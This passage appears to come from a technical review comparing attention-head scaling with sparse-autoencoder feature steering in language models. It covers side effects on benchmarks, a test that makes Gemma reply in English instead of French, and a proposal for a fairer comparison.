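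Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of controlled damage and consider it more useful for research than for products. Wu and colleagues cite a more favourable case, in which Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code. In that case, SAEs offered the best available trade-off between suppressing the behaviour and preserving the model's other abilities.

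Scaling heads can do similar damage. When Su and colleagues multiplied the "San Francisco" heads by 10,000, the model repeated the city's name, probably because the heads' outputs became much larger than everything else in the residual stream. With $s = -1$, the text remained fluent but became false. Asked for five cities in California, the model listed New York City, London and Chicago. With the "dog" heads reversed, it named the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. A fluency score would miss such errors. These errors are consistent with the low specificity of component circuits, though Su and colleagues suspect that the SAE feature used to choose the heads was itself too broad.

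The milder scaling for reasoning had little effect on other benchmarks. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (the target) | +0.83 | +2.35 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −0.08 | +0.41 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | −1.8 | +1.0 |

Llama's MT-Bench conversation score, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell by 0.07. Llama's largest loss was bigger than its gain in mathematics, so these results show that gentle scaling is fairly safe but not that it is worthwhile.

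Editing a feature only where chosen heads read it combines the two units and can limit side effects. Kamath and colleagues used this kind of edit to study attention.

### Heads and features on the same task

Su and colleagues also compared heads with an SAE feature, using the "French" concept in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model 3,188 French questions and tried to make it reply in English. Without intervention, 85.35% of the replies were in French. Reversing five heads reduced this to 1.66% (about 53 replies), and steering with the SAE feature at its best strength reduced it to 3.98% (about 127). The heads worked at the default setting of $s = -1$, while the feature required a search over many strengths.

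This narrow win for heads doesn't show that they are the better unit for control. Su and colleagues chose the heads using the direction of the same SAE feature, so the method for heads depended on the dictionary. They edited five heads at several depths, whereas the feature acts at one point in the residual stream. They report no scores for the fluency or accuracy of the English replies, so an intervention that damaged the answers more could have ranked higher.

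A fairer comparison would use the same model and the same example texts to choose both the heads and the feature, without using the feature to find the heads. It would tune the strength of each intervention on one set of prompts and test it on another. The researcher would adjust the two interventions until they left the same share of replies in French, then compare the fluency and accuracy of the answers and the model's performance on unrelated tasks. The test could also include MLP neurons, since Arora and colleagues found that a small set of them controls subject–verb agreement. Given the results of AxBench, it should also include a plain instruction to reply in English.
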